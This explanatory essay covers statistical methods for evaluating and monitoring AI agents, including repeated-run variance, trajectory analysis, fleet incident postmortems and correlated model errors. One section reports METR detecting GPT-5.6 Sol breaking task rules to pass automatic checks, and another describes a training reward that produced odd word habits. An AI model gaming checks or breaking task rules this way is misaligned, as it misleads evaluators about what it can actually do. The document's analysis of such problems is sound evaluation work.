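Repeating an evaluation takes far less compute than repeating a training run, and the basic record is just the number of successful attempts at each task. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks and both score 50%. Agent A always solves the same 50 tasks and never solves the others, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

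One measure that separates them is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at an item succeed. It is the strict counterpart of pass@k, which needs only one success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass^k is p^k. An evaluator who has seen c successes in n attempts at a task can estimate it as

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

and then average over tasks. For example, a task with 9 successes in 10 attempts has an estimated pass^4 of 126/210, or 60%.

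| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in four attempts (pass@4) | 50% | 94% |
| Four successes in four attempts (pass^4) | 50% | 6% |
| Standard deviation of the score between runs | 0 points | 5 points |

B is the better choice for someone who can check each answer automatically and let B retry. If they can't check the answers, A is better, as long as they know which tasks A can do.

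Agent A's score is the same in every run, which might suggest that its tasks are alike. In fact it is so steady because they are as different as they can be. For N tasks with an average success probability p̄, and independent attempts,

variance of the number solved = N × [p̄(1 − p̄) − V]

where V is the variance of the success probability between tasks. For a given average, the total becomes steadier as the tasks become more different. Agent B has V = 0, so the variance is 100 × 0.25 = 25 and the standard deviation is 5 tasks. Agent A has V = 0.25, and the variance is zero.

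The intraclass correlation, V divided by p̄(1 − p̄), is 1 for A and 0 for B. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends it as a measure of an evaluation's reliability, and notes that it reflects both the range of task difficulty and the agent's consistency. A good agent can therefore have a low intraclass correlation. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a value of 0, the same as B.

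### Ten runs on 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 set-ups, combining three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each ten times on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They found that single-run scores could differ by up to 6 points. The table gives their results for two set-ups, and the results expected with the same average if every task were equally hard.

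| Set-up | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym harness | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| The same average with equally hard tasks | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 with the nano-agent harness | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| The same average with equally hard tasks | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Both are closer to agent A than to agent B, so retries help much less than they would if the tasks were equally hard.

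The spread between runs can also show whether something, such as an overloaded server, raised or lowered the success rate of whole runs. If the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the DeepSWE-preview figures for one attempt and for all five determine its shape. Chance alone would then give a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues observed 1.5 points, so there is no sign that anything affected whole runs, although ten runs would reveal only a large effect.

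The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 differ by 37.4 points. In the results section, 24.9 points is the largest gain from one attempt to the best of five.

They calculate that each agent needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level, and 36 runs for an improvement of 1 point. These counts account for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks, so a 2-point lead that holds over nine runs could still disappear on another benchmark.

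Repeated runs also show how much of the variation in an evaluation's results comes from differences between agents and how much comes from rerunning the same agent. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents ran a simulated business ten times per model, 64.8% of the variation in final scores was between models and 35.2% was between repeated runs of the same model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* attributes about 54% of the variance in its scientific tasks to repeating the same configuration. These percentages depend on what the researchers compare. For example, adding one very weak model to *Business Arena* would raise the share of variation between models without making any agent more consistent.

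### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

Bjarnason and colleagues measured where two runs of the same task first differ. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at the recommended temperature, about 0.5% of the way through the run, and at token 56 at temperature 0.

In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. They then phrased the next step slightly differently, and one searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched a single file put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the other succeeded. This makes it plausible that small early differences grow into different solutions. But two runs can word the same plan differently, so an early difference in text is not evidence of a different approach. A better test would force runs to share their first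 steps and check whether their results became more alike.

Removing the randomness from a model's word choice doesn't reliably help. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks with nano-agent at the recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) compared random and deterministic word choice in three models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. With deterministic choice, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third.

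Unclear instructions had a larger effect. A request may have several reasonable readings, but the automatic checker accepts only one. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counts as success, GPT-5 solved 57.6% of tasks in all three runs, up from 45.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. Because the researchers took the clarifications from the checker's code, some of the gain may come from telling the agent what the checker tests for. A user with a clear purpose might never have experienced the unreliability caused by unclear instructions.

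They also counted the tasks that changed. With clearer instructions, the number of tasks GPT-5 solved every time grew by 48, after subtracting those it no longer solved every time. McNemar's test compares the two counts. If b tasks become reliable and c stop being reliable, it calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a result above about 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 60 tasks improve and 40 get worse, the result is 4. If 520 improve and 500 get worse, it is only 0.4, although the net gain is again 20. The test needs the results for each task, so two published averages aren't enough.

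Another agent that uses GPT-5 solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% every time, so it was inconsistent on about 42% of the tasks. The 36% may include some luck, because an agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 35% chance of solving it ten times in a row.

### When attempts agree more than a model predicts

Comparing many agents on many tasks requires a model of how likely each agent is to solve each task. A common choice is the Rasch model from educational testing:

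ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + θ − δ

Here p is the modeled probability that the agent solves the task, θ is the agent's strength, δ is the task's difficulty and α sets the overall level. Under this model, a stronger agent has a higher chance of success on every task. A real agent may be good with one software library and bad with another, so its true chance on a task can be far from p. Its attempts at that task then mostly succeed or mostly fail, so their outcomes agree more often than coin flips with probability p would.

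Statisticians call this overdispersion, because the numbers of successes vary more than they would under the binomial distribution, which describes coin flips. The beta-binomial model allows for this extra variation. For each combination of agent and task, it draws a success probability from a beta distribution with mean p, then treats each attempt as a coin flip with that probability. The larger the parameter κ, the closer the drawn probabilities stay to p. The correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(κ + 1).

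With p = 0.5 and κ = 2, for example, every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Four attempts at a task then all succeed or all fail 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for fair coin flips. The correlation is 1/3, so by the effective-number formula, four attempts count as 4/(1 + 3 × 1/3) = 2 independent ones. Over 100 such tasks, the standard error of the average is 3.5 percentage points. Treating all 400 attempts as independent would give 2.5.

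*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026 workshop) added this parameter to the Rasch model. The extended model fitted much better than the original on both AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. The ranking of the agents barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the usual methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The correction therefore matters mainly for judging whether the first agent is really better than the second.

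In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of statistical model to results from a search for 95 known security flaws in open-source software. Ten AI models made four passes each, with and without a briefing about the code. The beta-binomial version again predicted the results much better than the binomial one. (A smaller κ means more agreement between passes. The paper states the reverse, which contradicts its own result.) The confirmation is not independent, because Buran and Čadek are co-authors and everyone involved had ties to AISLE, the company whose system first found the flaws.

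In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw at least once, it missed that flaw in at least one of its four passes. No model found 11 of the 95 flaws in any pass with the briefing, and nine of those 11 were in C code. More passes help only with flaws that a model sometimes finds. Four passes by the best model found 65 flaws, while one pass by each of four models found 68 on average. The difference is small, and Simecek and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

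The parameter κ measures how much attempts agree but not why. Attempts may agree because the agent has a special skill or because the checker wrongly rejects its usual way of solving a task, and distinguishing these causes requires reading the logs.

Intervals can also be too narrow simply because they are calculated incorrectly. *AlphaEval* (2026) ran its best agent three times on work tasks from companies and cites narrow 95% intervals as evidence of stable scores. For human resources, it reports a mean of 35.91 with an interval from 33.77 to 38.05, which is the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. With three runs, a proper 95% interval would extend about 5.3 points on either side of the mean, compared with the reported 2.1.

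### Equal scores, different work

Even a full table of successes does not show how an agent worked. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 logs from 125 configurations of coding agents. Their rule-based program sorts each logged action into a category such as searching, reading, editing or testing, regardless of which tools the agent used.

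They then found 60 pairs of configurations that used the same harness with different models and had solve rates within 1 point of each other. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code, and how often the agent ran tests. In 58 pairs, at least three of the six measures differed by more than chance would explain. As a control, they repeatedly split one configuration's runs in half and compared the halves, which differed on three or more measures only 0.78% of the time.

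The control shows that the differences are real, but they may still be small, since with enough runs even a small difference can be statistically significant. The 60 pairs also share configurations, so they count as fewer than 60 independent findings. Two agents with equal scores may have solved different tasks, which could explain why they worked differently. Badertdinov and Golubev partly address this with examples in which both agents solved the same task in all five runs and still worked very differently.

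The differences also persist across projects. From a short profile of how each agent worked, without its results or the names of its tools, the researchers could pick out the same configuration from among 111 on unseen projects 85% of the time. The configurations hadn't all attempted the same tasks, which may have made this easier. In a smaller test that avoids this problem, 16 configurations attempted the same 111 tasks in five programming languages. Profiles from some languages identified the configuration in the others 90% of the time, while guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

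Raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its average number of actions from 31 to 54. It also increased the share of runs in which the agent inspected the state of the project after its last edit from 13% to 67%. Two agents with equal scores may therefore differ in how much they cost to run and how much checking they leave to the user.

### Comparing runs that succeed with runs that fail

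A developer usually wants to know which behaviour leads to failure. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a vocabulary for this called Act-ONOMY, with 10 broad actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories. A language model uses these terms to label passages in a log.

According to the labels, the agent in one failed run recognised that it should test its change, concluded that it couldn't, and submitted the change anyway. The researchers then labelled 32 runs of the same coding agent, half of which had solved their task. The pattern appeared in 4 of the 16 failed runs and 1 of the 16 successful ones. If the pattern were unrelated to failure, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

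Successful and unsuccessful runs differed most clearly in reflection, meaning passages where the agent examines its own work. In the last three turns, reflection made up 9.5% of the labels in unsuccessful runs and 2.8% in successful ones (the 95% interval for the difference was 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points). There was no clear difference over whole runs. The researchers call the comparison exploratory. The result justifies looking at more runs but doesn't establish why agents fail.

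*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used far more data, with 2,981 runs of agents that operate ordinary software, 701 of them successful. A language model found 15 recurring patterns and matched them to the runs. A sample this large makes luck a much smaller concern, but it doesn't make the successful and unsuccessful runs comparable.

Most failures occur on hard tasks, and agents also work differently on those tasks. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task 100 times each.

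| Task | Successes | Average steps | Failures | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Hard | 20 | 62 | 80 | 52 |
| Both | 110 | 29 | 90 | 48 |

On each task, the successful runs are ten steps longer than the failed ones, perhaps because the agent took time to check its work, but pooling the tasks makes long runs look like a sign of trouble. A developer who cut runs short because of the pooled result could make the agent worse. This is another example of Simpson's paradox, which also occurs in real logs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 trajectories, in which the link between length and failure reversed once they accounted for task difficulty.

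Repeated runs can avoid this problem because an analyst can compare an agent's successes and failures on the same task. This only works for tasks the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, which is every task for agent B and none for agent A.

Changing the suspected behaviour is a stronger test than comparing logs. Aggarwal and colleagues noticed that agents often stopped before finishing, so they had a second model review each run and give the agent feedback on what was still missing. The success rate of Gemini 3 Flash on 200 long tasks rose from 11.5% to 14.0%, a gain of 5 tasks, which is too few to rule out luck. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reports that giving an agent a dedicated verification tool substantially changed how it checked its work, while asking it to verify its answer hardly did.

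### Can a language model label the runs?

Because nobody can read thousands of long logs, much of this evidence depends on labels from language models. Gao and colleagues measured agreement on Act-ONOMY labels with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Level of detail | Two people | A person and a model | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 broad actions | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.76 |
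| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 120 detailed categories | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.65 |

The labels for broad actions look usable. On the detailed labels, people agreed with each other for only 30% of passages, and the models agreed with a person little more often. The pattern of submitting without a test depends on these detailed labels.

On those detailed categories, the three models agreed with one another far more than any of them agreed with a person. Agreement between models is weak evidence that their labels are right, because models trained on similar text may misread a passage in the same way. The comparison also slightly favours the models, since it covers only passages that all three had picked out. The check on Badertdinov and Golubev's program is limited for the same reason. The program agreed with the consensus of six language models on 82% of actions, but no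 person labelled the actions in that check.

Judges agree more readily on whether an answer meets a specific requirement than on why a run failed. In *AlphaEval*, two experts and a language model judged whether answers met 1,000 specific requirements, and every pair had a kappa between 0.69 and 0.78. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two language models from different companies read 150 runs and decided whether the agent, the checker or the task caused each recorded failure, and what kind of failure it was. They disagreed on 74 of the 150, and people had to review those.

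Some labelling errors do more harm than others. Suppose a bad habit occurs in 30% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones. A labeller that catches 70% of the real cases and wrongly marks 10% of the other runs will report the habit in 28% of failed runs and 16% of successful ones. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, but the habit still appears more common in failed runs.

Labelling errors are more likely to mislead if the labeller knows which runs failed. Suppose 10% of runs in both groups show a habit, and the labeller detects 70% of those cases but also wrongly marks 20% of the other failed runs and 5% of the other successful ones. It will report the habit in 25% of failed runs and about 12% of successful ones, though the true rates are equal. Analysts should hide the result from the labeller where they can, and have people check a random sample from both groups.

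### When one score mixes two kinds of run

A failure count can include runs that are poor evidence about the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined a public collection of failed runs and found that a model provider's content filter had stopped 45% of the hand-crafted cases. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Research on agent reasoning that used those cases would partly measure the effects of the filter.

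A count of successes can also combine different kinds of runs. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On its standard harness, METR detected GPT-5.6 Sol breaking the tasks' rules at a higher rate than any public model it had tested. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

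| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

According to the Transformer news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its set of tasks.

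Leaving out the disputed attempts biases the success rate. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks and would solve 30 of them if it always followed the rules. It breaks the rules in 10 of those 30 attempts and in 50 of the other 70, and every attempt that breaks the rules passes the automatic check. That leaves 20 legitimate successes, 20 legitimate failures and 60 disputed attempts. The success rate is 20% if the disputed attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. Leaving them out gives 20/40, or 50%, which is higher than the true 30% because the model would have failed 50 of the 60 excluded attempts had it followed the rules.

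Leaving out the runs in which the model broke the rules would be safe only if it broke them equally often whether or not it could have succeeded legitimately. That is hard to check, since nobody sees how those runs would have gone if the model had followed the rules. Counting them as failures measures how often the model does the task as instructed, but understates what it could do if it kept to the rules.

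The exclusion also left several of METR's most informative long tasks with no attempts. The time horizon depends heavily on long tasks, because they are where a strong model's success rate falls to one half. Without them, the estimate comes largely from shorter tasks, which explains why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The same problem can affect estimates of consistency. The 54% in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* covers only runs that scored clearly better than a trivial answer. If one configuration sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails completely, dropping the complete failures makes it look more consistent than it is. Dropping them can also remove differences between configurations, so the percentage for all runs could be higher or lower than 54%.

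METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were probably not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, not on its own three estimates. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

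## What does a fleet-wide average hide from those who monitor deployed systems?

After a company releases a model, many copies of it run at once and answer requests that testers didn't choose. Engineers call these copies together a fleet, and they usually monitor it with aggregate figures, such as the share of all requests that end in an error. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for GPT 5.5 in Codex*, a page on its public status site, states that its availability figures are aggregates across all subscription tiers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's availability may differ.

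A service can also be fully available and still give bad answers. In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some customers worse answers for weeks while others noticed nothing.

### Three faults at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the trouble to three separate faults that overlapped in time. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

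The first fault began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts, and the answers were worse. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On Amazon's cloud service, the share never exceeded 0.18%.

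The other two faults affected servers with Google's TPU chips. On August 25, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting that occasionally made the model choose words it should almost never choose. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Sonnet 4 had this problem until September 2, and two larger models had it for about three days.

The third fault came from new code for choosing the next word, released on August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates). The code triggered a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround had been hiding this bug, and Anthropic removed it because it believed the underlying problem was fixed. The same prompt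 could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected one small model and suspected that it affected two others.

During the routing fault, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

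Sticky routing, which keeps sending a user's requests to the same server, concentrates faults on fewer users without changing the fleet's average quality. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and 0.8% of all requests go to faulty servers. If the system routes every request independently, about 550 users reach a faulty server at least once, most of them only once or twice. If routing is completely sticky, 8 users get a faulty server every time and the other 992 never do. Those 8 users will say the model has become useless, and nearly everyone else will disagree.

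### Why it took weeks to find

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. Its first public account, which Willison, a software developer, quoted on his blog, described a single problem that had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Complaints jumped on August 29, but at first nobody connected the jump to that day's change in traffic, which had looked like routine maintenance.

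Anthropic normally checks its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases changes to a small group of users first. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault can disturb some steps without changing the final result. It also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the combined reports looked like random deterioration with no single cause.

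Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can see conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the answers they needed to reproduce a fault.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and has said it will run them continuously on the servers customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, and promised to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

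### How many graded responses would it take?

Anthropic doesn't say how far quality fell on the affected servers, so this example assumes that a grader accepts 80% of responses from healthy servers and 60% from faulty ones. With 0.8% of traffic affected, the fleet's average falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points, from 80% to 79.84%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, an analyst needs about

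n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

graded responses on each side. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance and the additional 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it.

| Comparison | Difference | Graded responses on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet before and after, 0.8% of traffic affected | 0.16 points | about 980,000 |
| Whole fleet before and after, 16% of traffic affected | 3.2 points | about 2,600 |
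| Faulty servers against healthy ones | 20 points | about 80 |

The number of responses an analyst needs to detect a drop grows with the inverse square of the share of traffic affected. If half as much traffic is affected, the average drops half as much and the analyst needs four times as many responses.

Even 980,000 is optimistic, because it assumes that nothing else changes between the two periods and that the responses are independent. Like correlated runs, responses that share a grader or an outage provide less information than the same number of independent responses. The average would also fall by 0.16 points, without any fault, if requests that score 16 points below the rest increased their share of traffic by one percentage point.

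Comparing servers within the same period avoids most of this, and an analyst doesn't need to know in advance which servers are faulty. A random sample of about 6,000 responses would include about 47 from the faulty servers. That is enough to find the fault if the log records which server produced each response, because the other responses measure the healthy servers very precisely. Without that record, the sample is nearly useless for finding the fault.

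If Claude recovers from most of its mistakes, the drop on faulty servers may be 5 points instead of 20. The whole-fleet comparison then needs about 16 million responses per period, while the direct comparison needs about 1,100 on each side.

### What has to be in the log

For each graded response, the log should therefore record the time, the server and its hardware, the model and software versions, and the settings. It should also record enough about the request to let analysts compare similar requests. In the routing fault, requests were wrongly sent to servers meant for very long texts, which may be harder to handle even when everything works. A fair test would compare short requests on those servers with short requests elsewhere. The log should also include a session identifier because, with sticky routing, 80 responses from two long conversations are not 80 independent responses.

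To tell whether a cluster of servers draws more than its share of complaints, an engineer has to know how much traffic each cluster handled, including the requests nobody complained about. If all the clusters work equally well, one that handles a third of the traffic should receive about a third of the complaints.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team collected such records. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had reported worse results, but the team saw no decline in its own use or in its headline metrics. The team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. It also trained models to predict from hour to hour whether users would keep using Codex, based on the software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription type.

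Evaluations on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines. The retention analysis gave this finding some support, and the team removed the machines. Either result alone would be weak evidence, because people leave for many reasons and a slight difference in one of many evaluations can be due to chance.

The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in under 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic's second fault had a similar symptom but a different cause, so a symptom alone doesn't identify a fault. Tibo, however, reports no single large problem that could explain a steady decline. Part of the explanation was a change in use. More sessions had become so long that the model had to summarise them and continue from the summary, which lowered accuracy.

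One of the team's first steps was to remove more than 60 feature flags, which are settings that turn parts of the software on or off. Sixty flags allow over 10^18 combinations, too many to compare no matter how good the log is.

Privacy need not prevent these comparisons. An automatic grader could keep only the score and the technical labels, and test prompts sent to live servers contain no customer's text. Engineers can also send the same test prompts to two server types, so that both are compared on equally difficult work. But test prompts only find faults that appear under test conditions. The compiler bug depended on batch size, so a test prompt run by itself might never have triggered it.

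### Separate changes, one complaint

In spring 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem, this time with the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month or more of complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Affected users |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Those who kept the default with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
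| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those who resumed a session with these models after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 to April 20 | Users of the same models and of Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic explains that each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration. None of the three was in effect between April 10 and April 16. A quality score for resumed sessions alone would have dropped on March 26 and risen on April 10, which would have pointed to the release that introduced the bug. But an engineer would have had to think of labelling sessions by how long they had been idle, and could not have got that idea from a list of servers or hardware types.

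As in 2025, neither evaluations nor Anthropic's own use revealed the problems at first. Two unrelated changes suppressed the deletion bug in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. At a success rate near 80%, reliably detecting a 3-point drop takes about 2,900 independent responses from each version, more than many benchmarks contain. Anthropic now tests every change to these instructions separately for each model and plans to release risky changes gradually.

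By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026), which quoted an AI executive at the chip company AMD calling the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In all three investigations, users reported the problem before the companies' metrics showed it. We can't tell from these cases how often such complaints are right, because companies are more likely to publish an investigation that finds a problem.

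A single cause can also look like several problems. On June 2, 2026, an incident at OpenAI lasted a little over two hours and affected three services (OpenAI, 2026). Programmers' requests took longer to start producing answers, the Codex service wrongly rejected requests, and ChatGPT users had trouble logging in. An engineer who sorted the failures by symptom would have seen three separate faults, although their shared timing suggested a single cause.

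### Finding a fault without knowing the label

Slicing by a known label works when the label is related to the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1, which did not seem alarming at the time. Some months later, an analysis found that responses written with an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

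This led the researchers to the cause, a reward that favoured creature metaphors in the training for that personality. But mentions also rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy setting, and GPT-5.5, which never offered that setting, used the words more than its predecessor did. A high concentration in one slice can help researchers find a cause, but it can also make the effect look less widespread than it is.

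When nobody knows which label matters, engineers can first group failures by the characteristics of the failures themselves. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in a database service that ChatGPT uses to search conversations and documents. The engineers assumed the crashes had a single cause. They studied individual crashes in detail and ruled out faulty hardware because crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine.

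The engineers made progress only after they wrote a program that examined the memory snapshot from every crash of the past year and sorted the crashes into two main types and a remainder. One type had a clear start date, came from a single region, and never occurred on machines that had been running for long. They traced it to one physical computer with a defective processor. The other type was spread over many clusters and came from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library. While the two types were mixed together, crashes of each type seemed to rule out the correct explanation of the other.

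The hardware crashes stopped when the engineers took the computer out of service. This is better evidence that the computer was at fault than the correlation alone, although weeks of stress tests never reproduced the error. The method suits crashes particularly well because, unlike mediocre answers, they are unmistakable and leave a detailed record.

For answer quality, engineers could instead compare servers by their scores over time. Suppose an unknown fault strikes 10 of 200 servers for half of a 200-hour record and lowers their success rate from 80% to 60%. The fault moves the hourly scores of those ten servers up and down together, with a variance of 0.1² = 0.01. If a grader checks g responses per server each hour, chance adds a variance of about 0.2/g, so two faulty servers have a correlation of

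0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2/g)

This is 0.05 with one response per hour, 0.2 with five and 0.71 with fifty. Some healthy servers will also correlate weakly by chance, but a set of ten servers that all correlate with one another at around 0.7 would stand out clearly, and clustering by correlation distance would find it. The engineers could then look up what the ten have in common, such as a chip type, a software version or a date of installation. (A synchrony index for the whole fleet could at best show that some servers move together, without identifying them.)

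Without the label, engineers would have to grade far more responses. Grading fifty responses an hour from each server adds up to two million, whereas comparing two known types of server takes only 160. In practice, engineers would first check signals that take no extra work to collect, such as retries, error codes or unexpected characters, and then grade responses only from the servers these signals point to.

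The approach also works only if the fault starts or stops during the record. If ten servers were faulty throughout, their scores would be lower but would not rise and fall together, so an analyst should also compare average scores. If traffic gets harder every evening, the scores of all 200 servers will be correlated. Subtracting the fleet's hourly mean removes that pattern and barely weakens the signal here, because only 5% of the servers are faulty.

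### When several systems fail the same person

Even careful monitoring of one fleet can't show what happens to someone who turns to another company's system after the first one fails. Suppose three companies' systems each fail 10% of users. Each company reports a 10% failure rate, however much the failures overlap. If the failures are independent, all three systems fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of users, but if they overlap completely, all three fail the same 10%.

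Measuring the overlap requires a table with a row for each user or item and a column for each system. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) built such tables for commercial services that recognised speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text between 2020 and 2022. They used eleven datasets and compared three competing systems for each task. The table shows four of the datasets, with the rate expected if the systems failed independently, calculated from their three error rates.

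| Dataset | Errors of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET (faces) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 21.7% |
| SHOP (text) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On four of the datasets, at least half of the items the best system got wrong were items that both competitors also got wrong.

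Systems can fail together more often than independence predicts without sharing a defect, because some items are harder than others. If each of three systems fails half the time, independently, on a difficult fifth of the items and never on the rest, its failure rate is 10%, but all three fail together on 2.5% of items, 25 times the rate for equally hard items. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another or for people. They had no trouble labelling the faces that all three systems had misread. Whether the cause is a shared defect or a hard item makes no difference to a person whom every system fails, but it matters to an engineer, who can replace a shared component.

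Improvements mostly helped people who could already get a correct result from another system. When one system improved from one year to the next, only 10% of the items it newly got right were ones that both competitors got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. On one dataset, Amazon's sentiment service corrected 303 errors, none of them on texts that both competitors had also misclassified. Its error rate fell by 2.5 points, but the number of texts that all three services misclassified stayed the same.

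Those services were narrow classifiers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, which kept agreement on correct answers out of the count. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random errors. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

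Models from the same company agreed more on these two leaderboards, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues report related findings from two groups working at the same time. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

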